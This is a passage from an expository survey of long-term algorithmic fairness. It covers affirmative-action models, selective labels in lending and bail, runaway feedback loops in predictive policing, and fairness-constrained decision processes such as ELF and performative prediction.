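| Before the quota | 63% / 72% | 63% / 72% |
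| First cohort after it | 54% / 72% | 72% / 70% |
| Second cohort | 44% / 72% | 71% / 72% |
| Third cohort | 36% / 72% | 72% / 72% |
| Eventually | 28% / 72% | 72% / 72% |

Promoting every member of group A with an unclear result raises the group's promotion rate from 44% to 70%, still short of group B's 78%. Employers can close the rest of the gap by promoting people from group A who failed the test or by turning away some people from group B with unclear results. If the groups are the same size, employers lose less by turning away people from group B. Trained members of group A are then sure of promotion, so more of the group trains, and employers soon have no reason to distrust its members.

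If group A is only 5% of the workforce, promoting its members who fail the test costs employers less, because there are so few of them. An untrained member of group A then has about a 40% chance of promotion, so fewer train. Employers must promote more members who fail to meet the quota, which further weakens the incentive to train. Coate and Loury call the result a patronising equilibrium. If the regulator lifts the quota, employers stop trusting unclear results from group A, and its promotion rate falls back to 44%.

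The usual fairness tests can miss this failure. Once training in group A has fallen to 28%, the two groups still have equal promotion rates, and every trained worker in either group gets promoted, so the quota satisfies both demographic parity and equal opportunity. But the false positive rate, the share of untrained workers who get promoted, is 69% in group A and 20% in group B. A worker's gain from training is the true positive rate minus the false positive rate, so a rule that equalised both rates would give the groups the same incentive to train.

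Coate and Loury prove that the bad result doesn't depend on the test having only three outcomes. They also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a quota will remove the stereotype if the test reveals little about who has trained, or if training is a poor investment for the average worker even under the strongest incentives. Neither condition guarantees a good outcome for workers, because employers may come to think less of group B instead of more of group A.

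Paying workers is safer than paying or forcing employers. Suppose a government bonus raises the value of promotion for group A from 0.90 to 0.96. Even while employers distrust the group, 67.2% of its members train, just above the two-thirds that employers require. Employers then start to accept unclear results, and training rises to 77%. After the bonus ends, training settles at 72%. The bonus fails if employers promote nobody from the group, because nobody trains for a reward they don't expect to get. Coate and Loury think a quota may then be the only way to make progress.

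The laboratory evidence is more encouraging than the theory. In *Some Experimental Evidence on the Coate and Loury Model of Affirmative Action*, Carlin, Kidd and Pot (2007) easily reproduced the result in which the stereotype disappears. Where the theory predicted the patronising equilibrium, participants invested more than expected. The researchers attribute this to a certainty effect, in which people put extra value on a sure reward. The experiment does not show whether teenagers choosing how hard to study behave the same way.

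### A temporary rule at the point of entry

Coate and Loury's main model gives both groups the same training costs. Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, instead assume that education costs more for members of a group with a poor reputation, meaning that few of its members have recently done well in skilled jobs. Equal treatment is then not enough to end the disparity, because a single hiring standard excludes more of the group with higher costs, which keeps its reputation poor and its costs high.

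Hu and Chen propose a parity rule that covers only temporary jobs, which workers must hold before they can compete for permanent ones. Firms hire the same share of each group into temporary jobs, using a lower education threshold for the disadvantaged group. For permanent jobs, firms hire anyone with a good enough work record. As more members of the disadvantaged group do well, the group's reputation improves and education becomes easier to get for its next generation. Hu and Chen prove that the market has a single stable outcome in which the groups have equal reputations. Once the market reaches that outcome, firms would hire equal shares even without the rule, so the government can drop it.

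The lower threshold doesn't weaken incentives the way the quota did, because firms can see how much education each worker has. A worker who falls short of the threshold gets nothing, and one who gets in must still perform well to win a permanent job. In Coate and Loury's model, by contrast, a firm that lowers its standard can promote people who haven't trained. A designer of a temporary rule should therefore ask whether people can benefit from it without preparing.

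Hu and Chen also show that their rule leaves some people better off and nobody worse off than hiring without it, provided firms want more skilled workers than they can find. If demand is met, extra skilled workers push down wages and the guarantee no longer holds. The proof also requires ability to have the same distribution in both groups. It doesn't establish how long equality would take, and reputations that depend on earlier generations may change slowly.

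### When parity equalises qualifications

*From Fair Decision Making To Social Equality* (Mouzannar, Ohannessian and Srebro, 2018) makes the simplifying assumption that an institution can tell who is qualified. With no constraint, it selects exactly those people. Suppose 30% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified. The institution can achieve demographic parity by selecting only half of the qualified people in group B, or by also selecting 43% of the unqualified people in group A. If it loses four times as much on an unqualified person as it gains from a qualified one, it will select fewer people from group B unless that group is more than 80% of the population.

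The share of a group that is qualified in the next round depends on how many of its qualified and unqualified members the institution selects in this one. Mouzannar and colleagues prove that selecting fewer people from group B leads to equality under fairly mild conditions, including that a qualified person is at least as likely as an unqualified one to be qualified in the next round. But the groups may level down over time, becoming equal at a lower level of qualification, because good candidates have less reason to qualify. Selecting more people from group A does not guarantee equality, but if the groups do become equal, the population ends up at least as qualified as it would have been without the rule.

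Mouzannar and colleagues apply this to the dispute over "mismatch", the claim that admitting less qualified students reduces the number who qualify in the long run. They conclude that either side can be right, depending on whether the groups eventually become equal. If they do, the rule can also increase the institution's total benefit over time when equality would have come slowly without it.

*How Do Fair Decisions Fare in Long-term Qualification?* (Zhang, Tu and colleagues, 2020) models an institution that sees only an imperfect signal of people's qualifications, and groups that may respond differently to the same decision. Being selected can help people improve, through resources or encouragement, or it can make them less motivated. Selecting people at random would isolate these effects.

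| | Refused: chance of being qualified next time (unqualified / qualified now) | Selected: the same chances | Long-run share qualified if it selects 20% | If it selects 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leg-up | 10% / 60% | 20% / 80% | 25% | 33% |
| Less motivation | 20% / 80% | 10% / 60% | 43% | 33% |

The long-run share of the group that is qualified is g₀ / (1 − g₁ + g₀), where g₀ is the chance that an unqualified person becomes qualified and g₁ is the chance that a qualified person remains so, both averaged over people selected and refused. Selecting more of the group raises this share when being selected helps people become or stay qualified, and lowers it when being selected reduces their motivation.

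Zhang and colleagues find the same pattern when decisions use actual thresholds instead of random selection. If the signal works equally well for both groups but the groups respond differently to decisions, demographic parity and equal opportunity both narrow the gap or leave it unchanged when the leg-up effect dominates. When loss of motivation dominates, neither rule narrows the gap and both may widen it. The disadvantaged group doesn't overtake the other in either case.

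The results are more mixed when the signal differs between groups. If unqualified people in the disadvantaged group tend to have lower scores than unqualified people in the other group, and being selected helps everyone equally, equal opportunity narrows the gap if the institution gains enough from selecting a qualified person. Demographic parity may narrow the gap or reverse which group is behind. If the groups would have become equal without any rule, imposing either one makes them unequal.

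Sometimes no threshold can make the groups equal. Suppose group A responds to selection as in the leg-up row, so its long-run share of qualified members can range from 20% (if the institution refuses everyone) to 50% (if it selects everyone), while group B's can range from 40% to 80%. The groups can be equal only between 40% and 50%, which would mean refusing most of group B. If group A's maximum were below 40%, the groups could never be equal. Better support for people after the decision would still work in such cases, because Zhang and colleagues prove that raising any of the four chances in a row increases the long-run share of qualified members.

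### Why one round can mislead

On the Federal Reserve credit data, the one-round model of Liu and colleagues predicted that demographic parity could lower the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity raised it. Zhang and colleagues ran many rounds on the same kind of data and got nearly the reverse. Demographic parity generally brought the two groups' repayment rates together, while equal opportunity sometimes widened the gap. The models also differed in how loans affect borrowers. Liu and colleagues assumed that a default lowers a borrower's score by twice as much as a repayment raises it, whereas Zhang and colleagues assumed that getting a loan improves a person's chances of being able to repay the next one. When Zhang and colleagues made those chances lower for Black borrowers, the gap grew. Neither team observed what loans did to these borrowers, so the contrast mainly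 shows how much the predictions depend on the assumed effects.

The system may never stabilize. Zhang and colleagues also simulated detention with the COMPAS data. When they assumed that detention made people less likely to reoffend, the reoffending rate kept oscillating in 29% of the settings they tried, so an evaluator who measured it in a single year could have caught a high or low point.

Meeting a fairness criterion in every round of decisions doesn't guarantee meeting it over all rounds combined. Valdrighi and colleagues cite D'Amour and colleagues (2020) among the studies that found this. Suppose a bank approves 50% of the applicants who would repay in each group in the first round, and 90% in the second. This satisfies equal opportunity both times. Group B has 100 such applicants in each round, but group A has 100 in the first and 40 in the second, because the rest have stopped applying.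 Over both rounds, the bank has approved 70% of the applicants who would repay in group B and 61% in group A.

Some recent theory judges fairness by how people's qualifications change. *A Causal Lens for Learning Long-term Fair Policies* (2025) defines long-term fairness as equal average gains in qualification across groups. A policy that widens the gap by helping one group more than another would fail this test. But if 30% of group A and 60% of group B are qualified and both shares rise by 10 points, the policy passes even though the gap is still 30 points. Someone who wants to reduce racial stratification would need a stricter test.

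### When incompatible criteria become compatible

The theorems on conflicting fairness criteria take base rates as given. Decisions can change base rates, and Valdrighi and colleagues report that Somerstep and colleagues (2024) showed how this can remove the conflict. In Coate and Loury's model, for example, employers can't both treat unclear results differently by group and have equal error rates before the quota. After a successful quota, 72% of each group has trained and employers use one standard for everyone. Promotion rates and error rates are then equal, and a given test result means the same thing in both groups.

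*Dynamic fairness* (2019) describes an even simpler route. Each group's average score loses a fixed fraction a in every round and gains an amount proportional to the group's selection rate P:

average(next round) = (1 − a) × average + c × P

Demographic parity gives both groups the same P, so both averages move towards cP/a. If a is 0.2, a gap of 10 points shrinks to 8 after one round and to about 1 after ten. Once the averages are equal, so are the thresholds, and the institution can satisfy parity without loss by choosing the best people overall. The averages become equal only if selection helps both groups equally. If it helped group A half as much as group B, group A's average would settle at half of group B's.

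Equal base rates make the criteria compatible but don't ensure that an algorithm meets them. In Hedden's coin example, the two rooms have equal base rates but different false positive rates, because the coins in one room are harder to predict. To meet the criteria, the groups must also have similar distributions of risk, or the algorithm must make no mistakes.

### Which facts decide the direction

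For the participation loop, a company needs to know how quickly each group leaves as its service gets worse, how many newcomers replace those who leave, and how much improving the service for one group worsens it for another. A gap is likely to grow when users react strongly to bad service, enough of them stay that small leads accumulate, and one system can't serve both groups well. Companies can count the users who leave fairly easily, but it is harder to count the people who never signed up because of the product's reputation.

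For the investment loop, the key quantity is how much preparing raises a person's chance of selection, measured separately for each group. A rule that increases this gain for the disadvantaged group encourages its members to prepare, and one that reduces it discourages them. A regulator also needs to know how burdensome preparing is for each group, and how selection and refusal affect people's later qualifications. Group size also matters because it influences whether an institution complies by selecting more of one group or fewer of the other.

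Measuring that difference requires knowing which rejected applicants had prepared, but employers and banks usually see results only for the people they select. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, prove that a disparity can be zero among the people selected without being zero in the population. Suppose a bank approves half of each group and 90% of its borrowers in both groups repay, so its own records show no gap. If 60% of the people it refused in group B would have repaid, but only 20% in group A, then the share of the whole group able to repay is 75% in group B and 55% in group A.

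## How repeated decisions distort the data

Police records can mislead in much the same way as a bank's repayment records, because officers find more crime where they patrol. If software uses those records to choose the next day's patrols, the records can become less accurate even if the amount of crime stays the same.

### Drug arrests in Oakland

Kristian Lum and William Isaac studied this problem in *To predict and serve?* (2016), using drug crime in Oakland, California. They estimated how many drug users lived in each square of a city map without using police data, by combining a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics with a 2011 national health survey. Estimated drug use was fairly even across the city, but two largely non-white, low-income areas had about 200 times as many drug arrests as the areas outside them.

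Lum and Isaac then ran an algorithm published by PredPol, an American company that sold crime forecasts to police. It predicts a crime rate for each square:

predicted rate = background rate + Σ θω × e^(−ω × time since the crime)

The sum covers past recorded crimes in the square. Each crime raises the forecast by an amount that depends on θ, and this increase fades at a speed set by ω, much as the risk of aftershocks fades after an earthquake. Lum and Isaac identified which squares the algorithm would have flagged for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was roughly equal across races.

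That gap came from the existing police records, since patrols had not yet added anything to the data. To study feedback, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20% more crime wherever the algorithm sent them, and fed those crimes into later forecasts. The gap in predicted rates between targeted squares and the rest of the city then widened. The study is good evidence that skewed records produce skewed patrols. It also shows that a feedback loop would follow if extra patrols recorded extra crime, but Lum and Isaac did not test whether extra patrols have that effect.

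PredPol objected that it used neither drug offences nor arrests, according to *The effect of differential victim crime reporting on predictive policing systems* (Akpinar, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, 2021). The Markup (2021), a news outlet that investigates technology, also noted that the study did not examine forecasts that police had actually received. Lum replied in *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias*, published by the Human Rights Data Analysis Group, that the Oakland data included reports that led to no arrest, and that any record covering some neighbourhoods better than others would cause the same problem. This reply defends the mechanism well but does not establish how large the distortion is for crimes such as burglary, which police usually learn about from victims.

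### Two districts and an urn

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) built a simple model of the feedback loop. One officer covers two districts, A and B, and an urn holds one ball for each recorded crime, labelled with its district. Each day the officer draws a ball, patrols the district on the label and puts the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, they add another ball with the same label.

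Suppose the urn starts with one ball for each district, and every patrol finds a crime wherever it goes. If the first draw is A, the chance of patrolling A the next day rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A second visit to A raises it to 3/4, and a third to 4/5. The chance that the first three patrols all go to A is 1/4 (1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4). Each district's share of patrols eventually settles, but it is equally likely to settle anywhere between 0 and 1, even though the districts have identical crime rates.

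A longer record makes the split of patrols more predictable but not more accurate. Suppose the crime rates are equal, but heavier past patrols in A have left 60 recorded crimes there and 40 in B. District A's long-run share of patrols will then average 60%, and will usually end up between 50% and 70%, so the loop preserves the old bias indefinitely.

Even a slight difference in crime rates can eventually send all patrols to one district. Ensign and colleagues prove that if a patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime in district A and an 11% chance in district B, all patrols eventually go to B. This happens because patrols in B record more crime, which leads to more patrols being sent there.

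This can take a very long time. On the average path, B's balls grow as the 1.1th power of A's. Starting from 100 balls each, B would need nearly three million patrols to reach a two-thirds share. The loop runs much faster when software gives less weight to old crimes, as PredPol's algorithm does. Ensign and colleagues imitated this by giving each ball a 1% chance of removal each day. They then used estimates of drug crime in two Oakland districts, 3.69 incidents a day in the first and 2.82 in the second. The first district should have received 57% of patrols, but over 1,000 simulated days the runs converged on sending every patrol there.

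### Correcting for where officers went

The remedy is to give a discovered crime less weight if officers were likely to be there anyway. Ensign and colleagues would discard each record with a probability equal to that district's share of patrols. Suppose both districts have a 10% chance of a crime per patrol, and police make 900 patrols in A and 100 in B. They record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. Discarding 90% of A's records and 10% of B's leaves 9 in each district. If B's true rate were 11%, the correction would leave 9 in A and 9.9 in B, which matches the ratio of the true rates.

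Police could filter the data this way without changing the forecasting software. When Ensign and colleagues tried it with PredPol's algorithm, the forecasts still fluctuated, but around the correct shares. The correction works only if officers are equally good at finding crime in both districts. If officers in A searched twice as many people per patrol and found twice as much crime, the filter would leave 18 records in A and 9 in B.

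Crimes reported by residents also weaken the loop, because they enter the record wherever the officer goes. Let d be the rate at which patrols discover crime in a district, r the rate at which residents report it, and w_d and w_r the weights on the two kinds of record, which add up to 1. A's long-run share of patrols, x, then solves

w_d(d_B − d_A)x² − [w_d(d_B − d_A) + w_r(r_A + r_B)]x + w_r r_A = 0

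The table shows B's share, assuming that discoveries and reports both match the true crime rates.

| Crime rate (A / B) | Share of patrols B should get | B's share with no reports | Reports have 10% of the weight | Reports have 50% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% / 10% | 50% | Could be anything | 50% | 50% |
| 10% / 11% | 52% | 100% | 62% | 54% |
| 10% / 30% | 75% | 100% | 95% | 82% |

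Reports almost remove the error when crime rates are similar, but forecasts are least useful in that case.

Residents' reports can be misleading too. Akpinar and colleagues simulated crime in Bogotá, using a survey that asked people in each district whether they had been victims of crime and had told the police. Even when the software used only victims' reports, the predicted hot spots moved away from high-crime districts where few victims reported and towards districts where more did. Such an error can leave a dangerous district with too few patrols. Guessing which groups report less is also hard. In one American study they cite, 44% of assaults in which both people were Black were reported to police, compared with 25% to 33% for other racial pairings.

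*Urban Representation Learning for Identifying Potential Disparities in Crime Reporting* (2026) proposes comparing each area's reporting pattern with those of similar areas. The comparison can show where to investigate, but it can't establish how much crime goes unreported.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

In lending, hiring and bail, the records lack data on certain people rather than certain places. Researchers call this the selective labels problem, because the decision determines whose outcome anyone sees. In bail, outcomes are missing for defendants the court keeps in jail.

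Suppose a bank needs a 0.8 chance of repayment to break even. It estimates that certain applicants from group A have a 0.7 chance, but the true chance is 0.9. It refuses them all, so it never sees the repayments that would correct the estimate. If it had made the opposite mistake, it would have lent to them, seen the defaults and revised its estimate. The bank therefore discovers its mistakes only when it has been too optimistic. Uncorrected errors are more likely for groups with few past borrowers, because estimates from small samples are less reliable.

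The bank can escape by exploring, which means approving some people to learn how often they repay. Suppose it makes 50 trial loans to these applicants, gaining 1 unit on each repaid loan and losing 4 on each default. If the repayment rate is 0.9, it can expect to gain 25 units and will learn that it should approve such people. If the rate is 0.7, it can expect to lose 25 units, and about 15 borrowers will default. Those borrowers may suffer lasting damage to their credit, while most of the benefit of exploration goes to later applicants. The bank could reduce this unfairness by forgiving defaults on trial loans.

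*Fairness under uncertainty in sequential decisions* (Lee, Padh and colleagues, 2026) discusses ways to limit exploration to applicants about whom a lender is unsure. One is to approve anyone whose estimated chance of repaying, plus its margin of error, exceeds the threshold. If the threshold is 0.8 and two applicants are both at 0.75, the one with a margin of 0.10 gets a loan and the one with a margin of 0.02 does not. Lee and colleagues distinguish this from affirmative action because it depends on uncertainty and not directly on group membership. The rejected applicant might still object to losing out because the lender knows more about people like them.

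The simulations provide little support for exploration itself. Over ten quarters of simulated lending, three ways of choosing whom to explore gave much the same results as no exploration. One likely reason is that the lender saw everyone's outcome in the first quarter, so it had less to learn than a real bank would. A different method, which also counted the estimated results of loans not made, reduced disparities at little or no cost in profit when the repayment data were biased. But its published training formula rewards the model for raising its predictions about refused applicants, so some of the improvement may come from inflated predictions.

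Exploration is much harder to defend in bail. A court would have to release, by lottery, some defendants it considers dangerous, and if it was right about them, they would harm people who never agreed to the experiment. If most crime is intraracial, as Huq assumes, many of those victims would belong to the group the court was trying to help. Refusing to explore also hurts people, because harmless defendants stay in jail and nobody finds out that they were harmless. Disagreement among judges is a less troubling source of evidence. If courts assign cases to judges at random and some judges release defendants whom others would detain, researchers can learn from those releases without a lottery.

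### Estimating the missing outcomes

A lender could instead use a model to predict how refused applicants would have behaved, but errors in those predictions can hide a disparity. In *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, Valdrighi and colleagues show that for the gap in ability to repay,

estimated gap = true gap + (r_B × e_B − r_A × e_A)

where r is the share of a group that the lender refuses and e is the average error in its predictions for those people. In the earlier example of a bank that refuses half of each group, 60% of the people refused in group B and 20% in group A would have repaid, and the true gap is 20 percentage points. If the bank predicts 40% for both, it is 20 points too low for B and 20 points too high for A. The estimated gap is 20 + (0.5 × −20 − 0.5 × 20) = 0.

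Valdrighi and colleagues designed a learning algorithm, SELLF, to avoid this problem. It trains its predictions on approved applicants, giving more weight to those who resemble people the lender refuses. It also discourages the lender from separating approved and refused applicants so sharply that few approved applicants resemble refused ones. To keep the true gap within a chosen limit, the algorithm aims to keep the estimated gap and the possible prediction error each below half that limit.

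SELLF was tested in a simulated lending market where repaying a loan raised a borrower's credit score by one point and defaulting lowered it by one. The gap below is the difference between the groups' true positive rates, and a lender's gain is the increase over its starting funds of 1,000.

| Method | Gap | Lender's gain |
|---|---|---|
| Profit only | 0.38 | 625 |
| Three methods that measure the disparity only among approved applicants | 0.30 to 0.41 | 627 to 630 |
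| A fairness method that sees everyone's outcome | 0.05 | 157 |
| SELLF | 0.03 to 0.05 | 246 |
| SELLF, with no loans to the applicants it is least inclined to approve | 0.05 | 326 |

The three methods in the second row did little or nothing to reduce the gap. Among approved applicants, the true positive rate is always 100%, so these methods had no disparity to correct. SELLF did about as well as a method that had access to every outcome, but it lost roughly 60% of the profit-only lender's gain. A private lender would probably need a legal requirement or a subsidy to accept that loss.

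The results were weaker in a simulation of admission to a Brazilian exam-preparation programme. SELLF had a gap of 0.12, compared with 0.15 for the method that ignored fairness, and no method got below 0.05. SELLF's guarantee also requires that every kind of person the institution might refuse has had some chance of approval, so exploration is still needed. In bail, that would again mean releasing some defendants whom a court would prefer to detain.

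### Models that retrain on their own results

Many institutions update their software as new data arrive. *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (Semsar, Waters and colleagues, 2026) simulated this process in Baltimore over 300 days. It compared PredPol's algorithm with hot-spot policing, which sends officers where recorded crime is densest. Each day an algorithm chose where to send officers, and the crimes they detected went into the next day's data, along with residents' reports in half of the settings.

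PredPol's algorithm was the most accurate on average in seven of eight settings. In six, it also had the smallest racial gap in police presence relative to crime. But it distributed officers across neighbourhoods more unequally over time in all eight settings. A version of hot-spot policing that used at least a year of records did so in three, and by the last day it was the most accurate in six. A short trial would therefore have favoured PredPol's algorithm more than a long one would.

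The direction of the drift depended on which crimes the data covered. With records of aggravated assault, PredPol's algorithm shifted officers towards Black neighbourhoods, but with records of all crimes, it shifted them towards white neighbourhoods in most settings. The simulation treats recorded crimes as the only ones that happened and assumes that patrols don't deter crime.

If patrols deter crime, they can weaken the loop or reverse it. Jabri (2023), in *Algorithmic Policing*, studied a large American jurisdiction that changed the crimes used in its PredPol forecasts in 2019. The software kept producing the old forecasts in the background, so Jabri could compare squares officers were told to patrol with similar squares no longer shown on their maps. Patrols reduced serious property and violent crime by about 3 incidents per 1,000 flagged squares, but may have increased recorded traffic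 incidents. Forecasts based on serious crime could therefore correct themselves, while forecasts based on offences recorded at an officer's discretion would tend to reinforce themselves. Even so, racial disparities in arrests widened for both serious violent crime and traffic incidents.

Retraining can also widen or narrow disparities in lending. In *Simulating Eutopia*, Palit, Das and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated lender on the applications and repayments that its own decisions produced. People who saw others in their group refused became less likely to apply. When the lender aimed for equal opportunity, it met the criterion early and then acted as if profit were its only goal. Between 15% and 26% of each group never got a loan, and women gradually stopped applying. When it aimed for equal average wealth, it closed the wealth gap, served nearly everyone and earned two-thirds of the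 maximum profit.

That result depends on the model's generous assumption that a default leaves the borrower no poorer, so lending to nearly everyone can hurt only the lender. In the model of Liu and colleagues, where a default lowers a borrower's credit score by twice as much as a repayment raises it, the same policy could leave the disadvantaged group worse off.

### Testing fairness with a distorted record

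Both decision-time criteria and long-run tests can fail if the evaluator relies on data that the decisions produced. In the earlier example of two districts with equal crime, police make 900 patrols in A and 100 in B, and record 90 crimes in A and 10 in B. District A has 90% of the patrols and 90% of the recorded crime, so the patrols look proportionate. If nothing changes for ten years, a long-run test based on these records will show a stable difference in crime and no sign that the software contributes to it.

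Worse, the record can make a good reform look harmful. If the police drop the software and make 500 patrols in each district, they will record 50 crimes in each. Recorded crime in B will have risen fivefold, and a before-and-after comparison would make the reform appear to have increased crime, even though only the patrol locations changed.

Palit and colleagues point out that if a group stops applying for loans altogether, two lending policies could affect people's wealth differently and still be indistinguishable in the lender's data. An evaluator needs at least one measure collected independently of the decisions, such as the health survey that Lum and Isaac used, but such measures are often too coarse. The main American survey of crime victims covers about 95,000 households, but according to Akpinar and colleagues it publishes reporting rates only for the whole country and for urban,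 suburban and rural areas, so it can't be used to correct the figures for two districts of one city.

A long-run test has one advantage here, because many outcomes that matter to people can be measured without the institution's records. Karlan and Zinman could measure how refusal affected loan applicants because they surveyed both rejected and approved applicants about jobs, income and hunger.

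## Designing algorithms for long-run outcomes

An institution that knows how its decisions affect people later can account for those effects when it chooses a decision rule. Liu and colleagues did this for one round of lending, raising the disadvantaged group's average score while limiting the lender's lost profit. The problem is harder over many rounds because each loan changes who qualifies for the next one.

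### Lending as a decision process

The standard tool is the Markov decision process, which has four parts. The state s is what the lender knows about an applicant, such as credit score and group. The action a is to lend or refuse. The transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), also called the dynamics, give the chance that an applicant in state s moves to state s′ after action a. The reward R(s, a) is the lender's expected profit. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. A policy is a rule that gives the chance of each action in each state.

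A lender that cares only about profit picks the policy with the highest expected value of

Σ γ^t × R(s_t, a_t)

where t counts the rounds and γ, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later profits. A long-run fairness goal adds a constraint, such as

|long-run outcome of group A − long-run outcome of group B| ≤ ε

The designer has to decide which outcome to compare. A constraint on the gap also allows levelling down, as a small example shows.

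Suppose a bank lends to two groups of the same size, A and B, and credit scores are either high or low. The bank lends to every high scorer and earns an average of 0.5 per loan, while it loses an average of 0.5 on each loan to a low scorer. A low scorer who gets a loan has a 20% chance of a high score in the next round, and one without a loan stays low. In each round, 10% of group A's high scorers fall back to a low score, but only 5% of group B's do, because group B has more savings. If the bank lends to a share x of a group's low scorers, and f is the chance that a high scorer falls back, the share of the group with high scores settles at 0.2x / (0.2x + f).

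| Share of low scorers who get loans (A / B) | Long-run share with high scores (A / B) | Gap | Bank's profit per person per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% | 0 points | 0 |
| 100% / 100% | 67% / 80% | 13 points | 0.23 |
| 100% / 50% | 67% / 67% | 0 points | 0.21 |

A bank that looks only one round ahead refuses all low scorers and eventually has nobody left to lend to. If it plans ahead, it lends to everyone, which leaves a gap of 13 points between groups A and B. Group A is already doing as well as it can, so the only way to close the gap and keep lending is to turn away half of group B's low scorers.

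### When the designer knows the dynamics

*Fairness with Dynamics* (Wen, Bastani and Topcu, 2019) showed how to find the most profitable policy that meets such a constraint. The method first solves for λ(s, a), the discounted share of time that applicants spend in state s and receive action a. Profit is the sum of λ(s, a) × R(s, a), and each group's average outcome is a similar sum, so the task is a linear program, which computers can solve quickly. The policy's probability of taking action a in state s is then λ(s, a) divided by the sum of λ over all actions in that state.

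They proved that the best fair policy may require a lottery, like the one in the example that selects which half of group B's low scorers get loans. They also proved that in some cases no policy satisfies the constraint.

They ran a simulation on credit-score data and assumed that being refused a loan makes applicants less able to repay later, perhaps because they turn to more expensive lenders. They compared the share of loan offers over time and allowed a disparity of 0.10.

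| Bank's policy | Disparity in loan offers | Bank's reward |
|---|---|---|
| No fairness constraint | 0.42 | 10.43 |
| Parity, ignoring the effects of decisions | 0.14 | 10.41 |
| Parity, allowing for those effects | 0.10 | 10.40 |
| The same chance of a loan for everyone, whatever their score | 0 | 10.00 |

Most of the improvement came from having a parity constraint at all, and modelling the later effects removed only the last 0.04. Wen and colleagues also set several parameters by hand, including the harm from a refusal.

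In *Designing Long-term Group Fair Policies in Dynamical Systems*, Rateike, Valera and Forré (2023) have the designer describe a fair steady state, a distribution of scores that stays the same from one round to the next, and then search for a fixed policy that leads to it. The population is guaranteed to get there from any starting point if people can eventually move from any score to any other and scores don't repeat in a fixed cycle. The small example meets both conditions. If 20% of group A and 60% of group B start with high scores, the policy that equalises the groups cuts the gap from 40 percentage points to 5 after five rounds, and almost to zero after ten.

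In simulations with real credit scores and assumed dynamics, a lending policy designed for long-run profit under an equal-opportunity constraint gave steadier results than policies retrained every round. It earned slightly less than a retrained policy that ignored fairness, and it could be unfair before it reached the steady state. Early fairness could also be misleading. When only repayment changed a borrower's score, a policy that aimed to improve everyone's ability to repay looked fairer than the equal-opportunity policy for about 40 rounds, then became much less fair.

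### When the dynamics are unknown

A lender could learn the dynamics while it operates. Wen and colleagues suggest that it begin by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, record how scores change, and then switch to the best policy for the estimated dynamics. By their formula, guaranteeing fairness throughout requires more than 100 billion applicants, even under favourable conditions, when there are four score bands in each of two groups, ten rounds per applicant, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of error. This is a worst-case figure, and a real lender would probably need far fewer.

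In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jabbari, Joseph and colleagues required an algorithm, throughout learning, never to favour one action over another with a higher long-run reward. They proved that learning even a moderately good policy could then take time that grows exponentially with the number of states. Their rule compares actions rather than groups, so the result does not apply directly to racial disparities. Rateike and colleagues prefer to estimate the dynamics before designing a policy, because learning by trial and error needs a lot of data and repeated deployment. They say their framework can also express earlier long-run targets, including the one in *Long-term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics* (Yin and colleagues, 2023).

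Weber, Metevier and colleagues (2022), in *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees*, avoid modelling the dynamics altogether. Their algorithm, ELF (Enforcing Long-term Fairness), uses records from an existing system. Each record includes the applicant's features and group, the decision, and a later outcome such as the applicant's savings rate two years on. It works as follows:

1. The bank sets a target for group A, such as its average savings rate under the old model, and a maximum chance of error, such as 5%.
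2. ELF splits the records into two parts.
3. It uses one part to train a candidate model that predicts repayment well and seems likely to meet the target.
4. In the other part, it weights the outcome of each member of group A. The weight is the new model's probability of making the recorded decision, divided by the old model's probability of making it.
5. It averages the weighted outcomes and subtracts a margin of error.
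6. If the result is above the target, ELF returns the new model. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found".

Suppose the old model approved half of group A at random. Everyone it approved later saved 8% of their income and everyone it refused saved 4%, an average of 6%. The new model would approve 80%. The weights are 0.8/0.5 = 1.6 for people the old model approved and 0.2/0.5 = 0.4 for people it refused, so the estimated savings rate under the new model is 0.5 × 1.6 × 8 + 0.5 × 0.4 × 4 = 7.2%. With 100 records, the margin of error is about 0.9 points, and the new model passes because the low end of the estimate, about 6.3%, is above 6%. With 50 records, the margin is about 1.3 points, so the low end falls to about 5.9% and ELF finds no solution.

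The method's best feature is its option to return nothing, which stops the bank from treating a lack of evidence as evidence of safety. But ELF can't evaluate loans to people whom the old model never approved, so the selective labels problem remains. It also assumes that a decision affects a person the same way whichever model made it. This would be false if, for example, wider lending pushed up house prices for everyone. The guarantee also holds only if the world has not changed since the bank collected the data, which is a bigger assumption when outcomes take years to appear, as Weber and colleagues acknowledge.

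| Approach | What the designer needs | What it offers |
|---|---|---|
| Planning within a disparity limit (Wen and colleagues) | The transition probabilities | The most profitable policy within the limit |
| Aiming for a steady state (Rateike and colleagues) | Transition probabilities that stay fixed | The same fair end point from any start |
| Learning in use (Wen and colleagues) | Freedom to experiment on many applicants | Disparity within a tolerance, even during learning |
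| ELF (Weber and colleagues) | Past decisions, their probabilities and later outcomes | A limit on the chance of missing a group's target |

### Stable models and optimal models

Many institutions do none of this and simply retrain their models on new data. *Performative prediction* is the name for cases in which a model changes the population it makes predictions about. Let D(θ) be the distribution of people and outcomes after an institution deploys model θ. The model's performative risk is its average error on that distribution:

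PR(θ) = average loss of θ on D(θ)

An optimal model has the lowest performative risk. A stable model is the best one for the population it has produced, so retraining leaves it unchanged. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives the intuition that the data a stable model produces can't refute it.

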